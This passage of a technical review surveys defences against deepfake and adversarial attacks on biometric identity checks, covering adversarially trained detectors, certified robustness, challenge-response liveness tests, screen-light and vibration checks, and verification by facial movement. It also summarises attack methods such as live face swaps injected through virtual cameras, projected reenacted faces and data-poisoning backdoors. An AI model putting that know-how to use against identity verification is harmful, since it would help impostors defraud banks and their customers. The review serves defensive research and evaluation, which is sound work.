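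Accuracy on unaltered pictures barely changed. The average AUC was 0.954 before adversarial training and between 0.943 and 0.955 afterwards. On Celeb-DF it rose slightly, from 0.798 to as much as 0.829. One likely reason is that 80% of the training pictures were unaltered. The other 20% seem to have been prepared before training, so they did not include new attacks on the detectors' weights as those weights changed.

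The test pictures also came from attacks on undefended detectors, so the 1.1% average for training on all three attacks applies to an attacker who has only an undefended detector. An attacker with a copy of the adversarially trained detector could calculate a new attack on it, and the study doesn't measure how often that would succeed.

### Liveness detectors

There seem to be no published results from 2025 or 2026 for an adversarially trained liveness detector. The liveness models that Xu and colleagues attacked weren't adversarially trained.

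A simpler approach is data augmentation with adversarial examples that already exist and so can't adapt to the developer's model. Developers could use UniAttackData, a collection listed by Xu and colleagues that has videos of 1,800 people and includes six kinds of adversarial attack and six kinds of deepfake, along with prints, replays and masks. The results for deepfake detectors suggest that a liveness detector trained this way might recognise those six kinds of adversarial attack but still fail on others.

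### Generated swipes in GANTouch

In *GANTouch* (2022), Agrawal, Mehrotra and colleagues used generated swipes to strengthen models that recognise people by how they touch a phone. Their main dataset came from 117 people. They described each swipe with 47 features and combined five successive swipes into one sample.

For each user, the researchers trained one generative adversarial network on that user's swipes and another on everyone else's. They labelled the first network's output as genuine and the second's as coming from impostors, then added both to the training data. They tried between 100 and 1,000 generated swipes and found that 250 gave the lowest validation error.

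Four types of classifier were tested with and without the generated swipes. The population attack used averages and spreads from other datasets, while the random attack drew every feature uniformly between 0 and 1. Each attack consisted of 10,000 attempts on every model.

| Attack | FAR with ordinary training | FAR with generated swipes |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 24–34% | 9–20% |
| Random | 9–27% | 4–23% |

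Without a deliberate attack, the models accepted 7% to 12% of other people's samples. They rejected between 2.9% and 4.5% of the owners' samples, so the added protection didn't come simply from rejecting owners more often. The models accepted samples from people in other datasets more often than samples from people in the same dataset, and the generated swipes helped against those from other datasets too.

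GANTouch also involves a min-max problem, but a different one from adversarial training. It trains its generators to produce swipes that their own discriminators classify as real. It does not train them against the model that decides whether to accept the user, so the generated swipes are data augmentation.

The attacks were also fairly crude. In the population attack, each feature was

average + r × standard deviation

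where r was drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0 with a spread of 3. Most features therefore landed more than one standard deviation from the average. The attack also chose each one independently, so a swipe's length might not fit its speed and duration. A careful forger would stay closer to the average and keep the features consistent.

Agrawal and colleagues didn't test attackers who had samples of the victim's swipes, and left such attacks to future work. The defence teaches the model to accept artificial swipes that resemble the owner's, and a forger who trains a generator on stolen swipes would produce much the same kind of swipe. The defence might therefore make this attack easier.

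The researchers argue that a continuous check can tolerate fairly high error rates because an attacker has to pass it repeatedly. If an attacker passes each check with probability q, the chance of passing n checks is qⁿ, so an attacker with a 20% chance of passing one check has a 0.8% chance of passing three. This assumes the results are independent, but an attacker who can send data directly may be able to resubmit a forgery that has already passed, perhaps with small changes.

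### Why a face swap lies outside the bound

A model that is robust within a budget e gives the same answer for an input and for every version of it altered by no more than e, but that answer can still be wrong. If a detector mistakes a new kind of face swap for a real video, robustness around that video only means that it will make the same mistake on slightly altered copies.

A face swap is also a large change to the attacker's own picture. It can easily change thousands of colour values by 40 levels or more, whereas a budget of 8/255 allows a change of at most 8 levels per value.

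The developer can't defend against forged typing by choosing a larger budget. The account owner in the first section had average times of 95, 70 and 85 milliseconds, and the stranger typed with times of 120, 150 and 110. Suppose adversarial training teaches the model to reject the stranger even if each time changes by up to 10 milliseconds. A program that submits the owner's averages changes the stranger's times by 25, 80 and 25 milliseconds, so the training doesn't cover it. A budget of 80 milliseconds would include the forgery, but it would also include the owner's typing, so the model would have to both accept and reject the same sample.

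Faces have the same problem, because any perturbation budget large enough to turn the attacker's picture into the victim's also includes real photos of the victim. A defence against face swaps therefore needs some other evidence that the video is fake.

The min-max objective also assumes that the training data are labelled correctly. Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues, in *Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems*, studied attackers who can tamper with the data. They added a fixed signal to the end of some impostors' recordings, relabelled those recordings as the owner's, and trained models on them so that an impostor could later be accepted as the owner by adding the same signal.

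The tampering weakened the models, but the signal did not reliably help impostors get accepted. For typing, one model's FAR rose from 16% to 24%, and it accepted 29% of recordings with the signal. In a picture-browsing task, the same type of model accepted only 25% of recordings with the signal, compared with 32% of ordinary impostors. The rate at which models accepted their owners also fell in every task, by up to nine percentage points, which might alert a developer who compared the model with an earlier version.

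### What certified robustness guarantees

Adversarial training provides evidence that particular attacks fail, but it doesn't prove that every attack within the noise bound will fail. Certified methods prove this for a given input. *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal as a condition that rules out every adversarial example within the bound, however much computing power the attacker has.

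Randomised smoothing, the subject of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), is a widely used method. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the answer can't change unless the attacker's alteration is longer than

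R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that the method gives no answer and certifies nothing if p can't be shown to be at least one half.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius R is 0.32. A colour picture of 112 × 112 pixels has 37,632 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a length of about 6.1, nineteen times the radius. A face swap that changed only 10,000 values by 40 levels each would have a length of about 15.7. The proof holds only within the radius, so it doesn't cover either attack. More noise would enlarge the radius if p stayed the same, but it would also make faces harder to recognise.

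Matchers need a different kind of certificate from ordinary classifiers because they have to compare people who were not in the training data. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) extends smoothing to embeddings, but its guarantee also covers only added changes of limited length. Another approach is to design the network so that its embedding can never change by more than the picture does. Paik and colleagues found that applying such a method to typical face-recognition systems certified only very small changes, so they developed another training method that gave larger bounds.

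Kim and colleagues later tested this certified matcher with their generated faces. At a FAR of 0.1%, it rejected 16% of genuine pairs, far fewer than the adversarially trained matchers did. But with 100 queries, between 76% and 91% of the generated faces passed. This is consistent with the certificate, which covers small changes to an existing picture, because the attack creates an entirely new one.

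Some researchers have certified face matchers against changes that people would recognise, such as a turned head. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) used 100 pairs of face photos and calculated the minimum share of altered versions guaranteed to leave a matcher's decision unchanged, which ranged from 60.3% to 97.6% depending on the type of change. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) set separate limits for pose, age, gender, smile and glasses by judging from a face generator's output how far each could change before the person looked different.

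These certificates allow much larger pixel changes, but only of the kinds the researchers specified. They cover whether a matcher still recognises the same person after the change. But in a face swap, the attacker wants the matcher to recognise the victim, and a matcher that is robust to changes of pose and age may recognise the victim more reliably.

### Cleaning the input and combining models

Input purification tries to remove an attacker's changes before the model analyses the picture. It takes less work than adversarial training because the model doesn't have to be retrained. The blur used by the winner of the 2025 competition is a simple example. Another team used a neural network to restore each picture, but its entries had an EER of about 13% on unaltered pictures. The two teams used different matchers, so the restoration may not explain the difference in their results.

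Kilany and Mahfouz describe a more selective approach that purifies only pictures already identified as adversarial, to avoid rejecting more genuine customers. This requires a reliable detector of altered pictures. Tremoço and colleagues report that the best overall detector in the competition missed 0.19% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean pictures. But the attackers were trying to fool only a matcher, not the detector.

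Purification is riskier for deepfake detection because a filter that removes the attacker's changes may also remove the traces of the deepfake. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) notes that researchers had not systematically studied purification-based detection of adversarial inputs for deepfake detectors built on modern pretrained networks.

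An ensemble combines the answers of several models. If an altered picture had a 20% chance of fooling each of three detectors, and their mistakes were independent, it would fool all three 0.8% of the time. But detectors often share training data or a pretrained network, so their mistakes tend to coincide. An attacker can also optimise against all the models together, as Zhou and colleagues did with a matcher and a liveness detector.

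### Testing a defence with an attack made for it

A defence can stop a standard attack without removing the weakness it exploits. Suppose a detector rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before analysing a picture. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded picture the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Researchers call this false protection gradient masking. The detector can still be sensitive to small changes, since raising a value from 23 to 24 changes the rounded value from 16 to 32. An adaptive attacker can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, then test the resulting picture on the complete detector.

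The same principle applies to the other defences. If the defence blurs the input, the attacker calculates the gradient through the blur. If it adds random noise, the attacker averages over many noisy copies, much as Hussain and colleagues did to make their fakes survive compression. An attack on an adversarially trained model has to start from that model's final weights.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) warns that testing mistakes often make models look more robust than they are. Many researchers use AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks, because it is less easily misled by gradient masking than a single gradient attack. AutoAttack is a useful minimum test, but a fixed set of attacks can't cover every defence.

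Some results should make a buyer suspicious even if no one has run a new attack. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it, and extra steps or a larger budget shouldn't reduce the success rate. One liveness model that Xu and colleagues tested failed the first check, because spoofs made on another model passed more often than spoofs made with its own gradient.

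## Asking the person to act: challenge-and-response checks

Passive detectors, including adversarially trained ones, score whatever video the attacker chooses to send. A challenge limits that choice. The service picks a random instruction, such as turning the head or covering one eye, and examines the video recorded while the customer carries it out.

A challenge can rule out recordings. If an app asks for three different gestures out of eight in random order, there are 8 × 7 × 6, or 336, possible sequences, so a recording of one fixed sequence would fit about one session in 336. A challenge can also cause a live deepfake generator to make visible errors by creating conditions it handles badly. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed this use, with tasks that are easy for a person but hard for a generator.

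### Why performing the gesture isn't enough

A check that only confirms that the person made the requested gesture will accept a live face swap, because the swapped face copies the attacker's movements. LiveBugger got past commercial action checks even with clips prepared in advance.

An attacker can also show the camera a reenacted face without injecting video. In *Securing Face Liveness Detection Using Unforgeable Lip Motion Patterns*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a $35 projector to cast a reenacted face onto a plain $9 silicone head. Because reenactment can run live, the projected face could respond to prompts. Matching services from Amazon and Face++ accepted over 90% of the projected faces, and Microsoft's accepted 75% of those photographed from the front. These services had no liveness check, so the rates cover matching only, but the paper reports that the attack also got past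 typical liveness methods.

If a gesture makes the generator fail, the attacker may switch it off for a few seconds, perform the gesture with his own face and switch it on again. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) therefore looks for more than errors: it also checks that the caller performed the task and compares the caller's identity before and during it. The system was built mainly for cloned voices on phone calls, but the same trick would work on video. *Discussion Paper* (2023), on live deepfakes, warns of a similar weakness in detectors that run only before a call starts. A bank can reduce the risk by matching the document portrait against frames recorded during the gestures, as well as a good frame from before or after them.

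### Still and moving faces in the Brno study

Firc and colleagues measured how much gestures help against current face-swap tools. Six volunteers each recorded six genuine sessions and 12 attacks, for a total of 108 sessions. Half the attacks used DeepFaceLive and half FaceFusion, with the output injected live through a virtual camera. The researchers matched the 24 impersonated people to the volunteers by gender and ethnic group, because a mismatch tends to spoil a swap. Each session began with two seconds of sitting still, followed by five to nine gestures in random order. UCF, the detector used for the comparison, had not been trained on either tool's output.

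UCF's AUC was 0.878 on the still seconds and 0.988 when its scores were averaged over the gestures, an improvement of 0.110 (95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.161). The averaged AUC was 0.987 with only the first five gestures, and between 0.983 and 0.998 when any one volunteer was left out.

Some of this improvement may come from having more video. The still score comes from one short clip, while the other averages at least five, and averaging reduces random error even if nobody moves. If the scores followed normal distributions with the same spread, and the clips were independent, then

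AUC for n clips = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(AUC for one clip))

If their errors were independent, four still clips would raise the result from 0.878 to 0.990. Clips from one session share a face, a room and a camera, so the real gain from filming a still person for longer would be smaller. The study did not include a longer still recording for comparison, so it is stronger evidence for the whole procedure than for the gestures themselves.

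The AUCs for each kind of gesture show a smaller and less even effect:

| What the person did | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sat still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Did two things at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Covering the face lowered the AUC against FaceFusion from 0.910 to 0.840, the only one of the eight differences from sitting still with a 95% interval that excludes zero. Even this result is tentative, because the researchers didn't adjust the intervals for making eight comparisons.

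They suspect FaceFusion's occlusion mask, which leaves a hand in front of the face untouched and so avoids the errors that the gesture should cause. They never ran FaceFusion without the mask, so they couldn't confirm this. The hand may instead hide evidence from the detector. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) found that every kind of occlusion it tested lowered detection accuracy, and that emotional expressions also made fakes harder to detect. But the mask is the more likely cause, because hidden evidence should have hurt UCF against both tools, and UCF's AUC against DeepFaceLive rose slightly.

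The complete system accepted 2.8% of attacks (its APCER) and rejected 11.1% of genuine users (its BPCER), but both rates exclude sessions that timed out, which the researchers did not count. In normal use the system would reject anyone who ran out of time, so it may turn away more than 11.1% of genuine users and miss fewer than 2.8% of attacks. The volunteers were aged 24 to 51, came from one broad ethnic group and sat in diffuse daylight, so either rate could differ for a bank's customers.

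### When a hand in front of the face worked

Four years earlier, covering the face with a hand had been the best of eight tasks in a much larger collection. For *GOTCHA*, Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) filmed 47 people doing tasks such as turning the head, putting on sunglasses and pressing a finger into the cheek. They then made about 56,000 fakes of the participants impersonating one another, using LIA, which reenacts faces, and FSGAN and DeepFaceLab, which swap them.

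The hand often disappeared behind the generated face. Only 6% of FSGAN's fakes and 11% of the others still showed the required hand movement, so a program that only checked for the hand would have caught most of them. Across all the tasks, a missing action added about three times as much to the automatic score as a visible loss of quality. FaceFusion's mask stops the hand from disappearing. Head movement, by contrast, was the least effective task in 2022, when about 98% of the face swaps reproduced it, but had some of the highest AUCs in the Brno study. The two studies used different detectors and measures, so their rankings aren't strictly comparable, but they support Firc and colleagues' advice to retest gestures as the tools change.

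The automatic score in *GOTCHA* had an AUC of 0.801, while two ordinary deepfake detectors were close to chance. However, the score compared each fake with a genuine video of the victim doing the same task, which a bank would not have. Human reviewers did better, with an AUC of 0.886. They had first passed a test on recognising typical errors, and they did not judge LIA's output, which was too easy to spot.

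Mittal and colleagues also tested an attacker who prepares for the tasks. They trained DeepFaceLab for about three weeks on more varied pictures of the victim and gave it a mask made for that person. It then performed much better, especially when the face was covered. When reviewers saw four tasks in a row, their suspicion scores for these fakes rose to nearly 90%, above the 37% threshold used earlier. A longer sequence may also raise suspicion of honest people, since a single task increased the scores of genuine videos by 12%.

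### Response time as evidence

In the Brno study, attacks took longer than genuine sessions to pass the gesture check for all six volunteers, typically by one second. The median time per gesture was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 3.6 with FaceFusion and 4.0 with DeepFaceLive. Average response time alone distinguished attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.732. Timing worked best when people covered their faces, with an AUC of 0.800 for single gestures. UCF did worst against FaceFusion on that gesture, so timing could help there.

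The cause of the delay isn't clear. FaceFusion's swapping model needed only about 0.05 seconds a frame in the speed tests described earlier, so much of the extra half second probably came from elsewhere. The virtual camera may have added some, and the program that recognises gestures may have needed longer when the swap distorted the face. An attacker could shorten the virtual camera's delay with better equipment.

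A bank would also have to allow for slow connections. All the Brno sessions ran on one server, but a customer with a poor mobile signal might appear as slow as an attacker. Firc and colleagues recommend setting any time threshold separately for each service.

### Light from the screen

A service can also change the light on the customer's face and check whether the face reflects it as a real one would. In *Face Flashing* (2018), a server chooses a random series of pictures to show on the phone's screen. Each is a plain colour or a lit area on a coloured background, and lasts one screen refresh. The camera records the light reflected from the customer's face. An attacker who holds up a second screen would have to work out the right reflection and display it before the next refresh, and *Deep Learning meets Liveness Detection* (2021) explains that the two screens are very hard to synchronise.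 The method's accuracy was 97.3% to 98.8%, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers develop new liveness detection method for facial verification*.

Screen light can also reveal the shape of a face. FaceRevelio, described in Purdue University's *A new face liveness detection system prevents 2D spoofing attacks*, lights the face in several ways and reconstructs its depth in 1.13 seconds, without asking the customer to do anything. A photo or a screen comes out flat, but a face projected onto a silicone head would show depth.

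These methods target objects held up to a camera, as does *Enhancing Mobile Face Anti-Spoofing* (2023), which tested screen flashes on 12,660 live and spoofed videos. An injected face swap is different because the light falls on the attacker's own face, which has normal depth and reflects it immediately. The swap takes its lighting from the attacker's video, so it may carry the correct reflection over to the victim's face. When Mittal and colleagues asked people to use a flash, 83% of FSGAN's fakes reproduced the changes in brightness, as did 52% of those from each of the other two generators.

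Reenactment should have more trouble with reflected screen light, because it keeps the lighting of the victim's photo. Shang and Wu (2020), in *Protecting Real-time Video Chat against Fake Facial Videos Generated by Face Reenactment*, used this light to detect such fakes, but tested the method with only ten volunteers and one reenactment tool. The light sequence must also stay unpredictable, and researchers found a way to fix the colours of WeChat's sequence in advance.

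Reflections in the eye are harder to fake because they contain a small image of the screen. Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing*, display a distinctive pattern and look for its reflection in the caller's corneas, though they tested this largely in simulation. The pupil's reaction to light is a weaker sign. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite high error rates for it and suggest using it only to support other checks.

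*Building Secure and Engaging Video Communication by Using Monitor Illumination* (2024) replaces the special pattern with the normal changes in a monitor's light. This is less intrusive during a call, but a webcam must first record each user watching videos for about 30 minutes. An employer might arrange that, but a bank could hardly expect it of a new customer.

### Vibration and sound

*Shaking the Fake* (Xie and Luo, 2024) describes SFake, a system that vibrates the phone in a random rhythm. The phone moves by only about 1.5 thousandths of a millimetre, but the camera can't refocus fast enough, so the picture blurs slightly. A face-swap tool draws a new face for each frame and usually fails to copy such faint blur.

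SFake measures sharpness by the variance of edge strength in small areas of the face. If a sharp edge gives four neighbouring pixels strengths of 0, 0, 8 and 0, the variance is 12. If blur spreads the edge over two pixels, giving 0, 4, 4 and 0, the variance falls to 4. On a real face, the variance drops and recovers in time with the motor. SFake tests only whether the face's sharpness follows the vibration, without comparing the face with the background.

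In tests with 15 people, eight phones and five swap tools, SFake was 95.2% to 98.8% accurate, although the researchers had trained it on fakes from only one of the tools. They cut ten overlapping four-second clips from each 20-second video and chose training clips at random, so some of the same footage probably appeared in both training and testing. Accuracy on new footage may therefore be lower.

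The phone was also in a stand. When someone held it, accuracy fell to 58%, close to guessing. Measuring larger areas raised accuracy to 87%, and moving the areas to follow the outline of the face raised it to 92%. SFake also needs the customer to keep still for about four seconds and the phone to record video of at least 1920 × 1080 pixels. Some phones had to use their rear camera because the front one couldn't zoom.

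A random rhythm stops an attacker from preparing the blur in advance, but the command to vibrate goes to the attacker's own phone. Someone who controls that phone could read the rhythm and blur the generated face to match. Xie and Luo argue that varying the rhythm and the classifier would make evasion difficult, but they didn't test an attacker who adds blur deliberately.

Zhou and colleagues propose FaceLip as a defence against their projected-face attack. It plays random, inaudible sounds and records the echoes from the customer's moving lips. In tests with 44 people, its EER was about 5%. A live attacker's lips also move, so FaceLip compares the movement with earlier recordings of the customer, which a bank doesn't have when someone opens an account. FaceLip also assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the phone, an assumption that injection attacks violate.

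*Event-based Live­ness Detection using Temporal Ocular Dynamics* (2026) asks for a blink or a quick eye movement and films it with an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. The study is exploratory and deals with replays, and ordinary phones don't have such a camera. None of these physical tests is aimed at robot faces. Chen and Xu point out that a robot face doesn't break when the scene changes, because it isn't generated.

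### Time, failed attempts and customers who can't comply

Genuine users take a median of 3.1 seconds per gesture, so six gestures take about 19 seconds, plus the time spent holding each position. Every extra gesture also gives an honest customer another chance to fail. A customer with a 95% chance of completing each gesture in time will complete three in a row in 86% of sessions and six in 74%.

Some tasks are also unwelcome. Mittal and colleagues asked 25 participants how willing they would be to do each one to verify themselves in an online meeting. Turning the head was the most acceptable task, covering the face with a hand came second, and using a flash was the least acceptable. The participants had already agreed to be filmed doing all the tasks, so a bank's customers may be less cooperative.

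There seem to be no published failure rates for older or disabled customers, and the oldest Brno volunteer was 51. Some problems are easy to foresee: a stiff neck limits head turns, facial paralysis limits expressions, and a blind customer can't follow instructions that appear only on the screen. Flashing light can be dangerous for people with photosensitive epilepsy. If ordinary hand movement reduced SFake's accuracy almost to chance, a customer with a tremor may do worse still, even after the corrections. Where a check measures response time, a customer who needs one more second per gesture would look like a typical attack.

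*A-Live* (2026) avoids the problem by dropping the task and using ordinary sensors to look for tiny muscle movements. A service that keeps its gestures could allow more time, though this weakens timing as evidence. It could also let customers choose the gesture, but an attacker would then pick the one his tool handles best, which with FaceFusion might be covering his face. It would be safer to let customers rule out gestures they can't perform and have the service choose at random from the rest, provided that enough of the remaining gestures still expose current tools.

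## Verifying a person by how the face moves

A verification service can study a customer's spontaneous movements as well as the gestures it requests. In a live face swap or reenactment, the face looks like the victim's, but the smiles, nods and raised eyebrows are the attacker's. If these habits differ enough from person to person, a verifier could use them to detect the impostor, however realistic the generated face is.

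People can recognise one another by how their faces move. In *Avatar Fingerprinting for Authorized Use of Synthetic Talking-Head Videos*, Prashnani, Nagano and colleagues describe an experiment in which psychologists put actors' facial movements onto an average head, and viewers could still tell the actors apart.

Automatic methods track the movement of a face, remove as much of its appearance as they can, and reduce the movement to an embedding. They then compare the embedding with reference video of the person the speaker claims to be.

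### One model per politician

Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*, built a separate model for each of five American politicians. Software measured 20 features in every frame: the strength of 16 facial muscle movements, two head rotations, and the width and opening of the mouth. For each 10-second clip, the researchers calculated how closely the features in each of the 190 possible pairs rose and fell together.

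Suppose a speaker's brow rises by 0, 1, 2 and 1 millimetres in four frames while the head tilts up by 0, 2, 4 and 2 degrees. The two movements have a correlation of 1, calculated without using skin, hair or lighting. If an impostor raises the brow by the same amounts while the head tilts by 4, 2, 0 and 2 degrees, the correlation is −1.

Each model was trained only on genuine video, from 2.2 hours for Elizabeth Warren to 12.5 hours for Barack Obama. The review version of *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* gives average AUCs of 0.92 to 0.98 for 10-second clips. For Obama, the AUC was 0.95 against face swaps and 0.97 against reenactments, but only 0.83 against lip-sync fakes, which alter the mouth in real footage and so keep most of the real person's movements. Using only the 29 most helpful correlations raised the lip-sync figure to 0.95, but the researchers chose those correlations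 using a sample of the same fakes.

With all 190 correlations and a threshold that accepted 1% of face-swapped clips, the model rejected 39% of Obama's real ones.

### One model for everybody

Few people have hours of video online. *ID-Reveal* (Cozzolino, Rössler and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a single network that can check anyone for whom some reference video exists. The network was trained on real videos of 5,120 people, without any deepfakes.

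Their software fits a three-dimensional face model to each frame and describes it with 62 numbers: 40 for the shape of the face, 10 for its expression and 12 for the position of the head. The network turns about two seconds of these numbers into an embedding. Because it could recognise people by shape alone, the researchers trained a second network to fool it by combining one person's shape with another's expressions. The second network works on one frame at a time and can't reproduce the timing of a person's movements, so the first has to learn from that timing. To check a new video, the software finds the smallest distance between the video's embeddings and those of the reference videos, and compares it with a threshold.

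On videos of 28 actors, ID-Reveal had an AUC of 0.96 for face swaps and 0.87 for reenactments. Under heavy compression, the AUCs were similar, at 0.94 and 0.90. It also had an AUC of 0.94 on 160 fakes made with FOMM, the reenactment method that did well against commercial services in 2022. The higher score for face swaps may partly reflect head shape, since a swap leaves the driver's own head around the new face.

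### Who is driving the avatar

Some video-call systems save bandwidth by animating a portrait of the speaker. Since even an honest caller then appears as a synthetic face, a deepfake detector can't distinguish honest callers from impostors. In 2024, Prashnani and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed identifying the person whose movements drive the face, a task they called avatar fingerprinting.

Researchers used three reenactment tools to make more than 650,000 videos of 161 people. Each video animated a person's portrait with either their own facial movements or someone else's. The verifier tracked how the distances between points on the face changed over time. Its average AUC was 0.85, and 0.83 on tools not used in its training.

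Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing*, removed appearance by subtraction. Suppose the features of frame t are the sum of a fixed appearance a and a movement m(t). Then

f(t + 1) − f(t) = [a + m(t + 1)] − [a + m(t)] = m(t + 1) − m(t)

and the appearance cancels out. On 2.6-second clips of 35 people who weren't in the training data, this gave an AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.853 for the 2024 method. Without the subtraction, the AUC was 0.649.

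A single still frame gave 0.610. It would have given 0.5 if only movement mattered, because the videos in each comparison showed the same face. The still frame may have revealed a typical expression, or a distortion that appears when the driver's face doesn't fit the portrait. Some of the 0.877 could come from the same clues. Chapariniya and colleagues also cite Sahadewa and colleagues, who found that such models can learn which collection a driving video came from instead of who is in it.

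For a bank, 0.877 is modest. If genuine and impostor scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a service that rejected 5% of genuine users would accept about half of the impostors.

The three tools in those tests are now old. In *Leveraging Avatar Fingerprinting*, Pedrouzo-Rodriguez, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used three newer ones to animate 109 people from two collections of acted speech, CREMA-D and RAVDESS. Their best system averaged the scores of three models, one of which tracked 109 points on the face. The table gives its AUC on two- to three-second clips from CREMA-D. The figures outside the matching pairs are derived from the differences the paper reports.

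| Trained on | Tested on GAGAvatar | Tested on LivePortrait | Tested on HunyuanPortrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAGAvatar | 0.938 | 0.861 | 0.854 |
| LivePortrait | 0.784 | 0.952 | 0.793 |
| HunyuanPortrait | 0.791 | 0.867 | 0.876 |
| All three | 0.864 | 0.896 | 0.826 |

The system performed best when it was trained only on the attacker's tool, which a bank can't arrange. Training on all three tools gave more consistent results but never matched training on the attacker's tool alone. Facial movement still identifies a person after passing through a modern generator, but the verifier also learns how a particular generator renders that movement.

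Systems trained on CREMA-D scored much lower on RAVDESS, but most of that drop seems to come from RAVDESS being a harder test. Pedrouzo-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from the drop that changing the collection of source videos is just as serious a problem. With GAGAvatar, the system trained on CREMA-D scored 0.842 on RAVDESS, slightly better than the 0.830 of the system trained on RAVDESS. The two were nearly equal with HunyuanPortrait, and the loss was large only with LivePortrait, from 0.794 to 0.675. The RAVDESS test had just eight people, so these comparisons are rough.

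### Traces of the driver in compressed calls

The method with the highest scores has access to more than the finished video. In an AI-compressed call, the sender transmits one portrait at the start and then a short code for the pose and expression in each frame. The receiver's software generates the video from the portrait and the codes. An attacker can send the victim's portrait and then codes computed from his own face.

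Vahdati, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking Puppeteers*, found that these codes also carry traces of the sender's anatomy, such as the distance between the eyes or the curve of the jaw. Their system calculates

cos(h₁(code of the current frame), h₂(code of the portrait))

where h₁ and h₂ are small networks trained to bring out identity. During training, the similarity has to be high for one person in different poses and low for different people in the same pose. This stops the networks from treating two people as one because both are looking to the left. A further network combines the scores from 40 frames, or about 1.3 seconds.

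Across five generators and three collections of video, the average AUC was 0.971. It fell to 0.925 when the researchers trained on only 46 people and tested on the other two collections. With ten frames instead of 40, the AUC was about 0.77. The user doesn't have to supply any reference video, because the portrait is enough.

Much of this signal comes from the shape of the face rather than habits of movement, so it may be easier to remove. PersonaLive, the reenactment system described earlier, already applies the driver's head movements to the victim's proportions. An attacker who controls the sending device could try to correct the codes in a similar way before sending them. Vahdati and colleagues list extreme head turns, poor light and motion blur as the main causes of failure, none of which involves deliberate evasion.

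A bank that receives ordinary video doesn't get the attacker's codes. It could compute codes from the fake video, but those would largely describe the victim's face.

### How much video, and from what setting

The models perform better with longer clips. The Obama model's average AUC was 0.80 with two seconds of video, 0.91 with five, 0.96 with ten and 0.98 with 20. Chapariniya and colleagues saw a similar rise, from 0.813 with 16 frames to 0.891 with 128 frames (about five seconds).

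The amount of reference video needed is less clear. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022) relies on hours of footage and describes the approach as practical only for a few world leaders. *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms* also uses several hours, and analyses gestures and voice as well as the face. Cozzolino and colleagues used only the first six seconds of a video as the reference and the last six as the test, and got AUCs of 0.99 for face swaps and 0.87 for reenactments. Both parts came from the same recording, with the same camera, mood and occasion, so the result doesn't show that six seconds would be enough to recognise someone a month later. There seem to be no published figures for how accuracy grows with reference length.

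The method can become much less accurate when the setting changes. The Obama model was trained on his weekly addresses. On other videos in which he spoke to the camera, including a debate and a promotional film, its AUC was still 0.91. On interviews in which he looked at the interviewer or paused and looked down, the AUC fell to 0.61. Adding interviews to the training data raised it only to 0.82.

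ID-Reveal performed better, but its results depended on the reference video. When the reference showed an actor talking against a wall and the test video came from another setting, the AUC for reenactments was between 0.73 and 0.78. With a serious meeting as the reference, it was between 0.84 and 0.996. Cozzolino and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of movement in the meeting. A few short recordings of different situations may therefore work better as a reference than one long recording.

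The evidence on mood is indirect. The actors in CREMA-D speak 12 sentences with up to six emotions. Pedrouzo-Rodriguez and colleagues compared every clip of an actor with every other, so their scores reflect changes in both sentence and acted emotion, but they give no separate figures for either. The compression tests show that lower picture quality does little harm to the Obama model or ID-Reveal, but they don't isolate the effect of changing the camera's lens, angle or frame rate.

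No published test seems to cover people who switch languages, or whose faces move differently after an illness or with age. Results for older people are also too limited to use. One model's AUC was 0.889 for people aged 20 to 30 and 0.696 for those aged 46 to 60, but the older group consisted of two people.

### When the fake moves like the victim

An attacker could study the victim and imitate their expressions. Agarwal and colleagues tested this using face swaps of comedians who impersonate the politicians. The models distinguished the real politicians from the comedians' own videos with AUCs of 0.93 to 1.00, and from the face swaps with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98. However, comedians exaggerate to amuse an audience, and these comedians had no feedback from the models. Cozzolino and colleagues tested one imitator of the actor Nicolas Cage. A deepfake driven by the imitator came much closer to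 the real Cage than other deepfakes did, but ID-Reveal still detected it.

Software that generates the victim's mannerisms is a more basic threat, because the fake no longer carries the driver's habits. In 2024, Prashnani and colleagues noted that some generators tried to preserve the style of the person shown, but were hard to use on a large scale because they needed training for each person. *Avatar V* (2026) describes a system that doesn't need this training. It reproduces a person's talking rhythm, habitual expressions and gestures from a short reference video, and clones the voice from a short audio sample.

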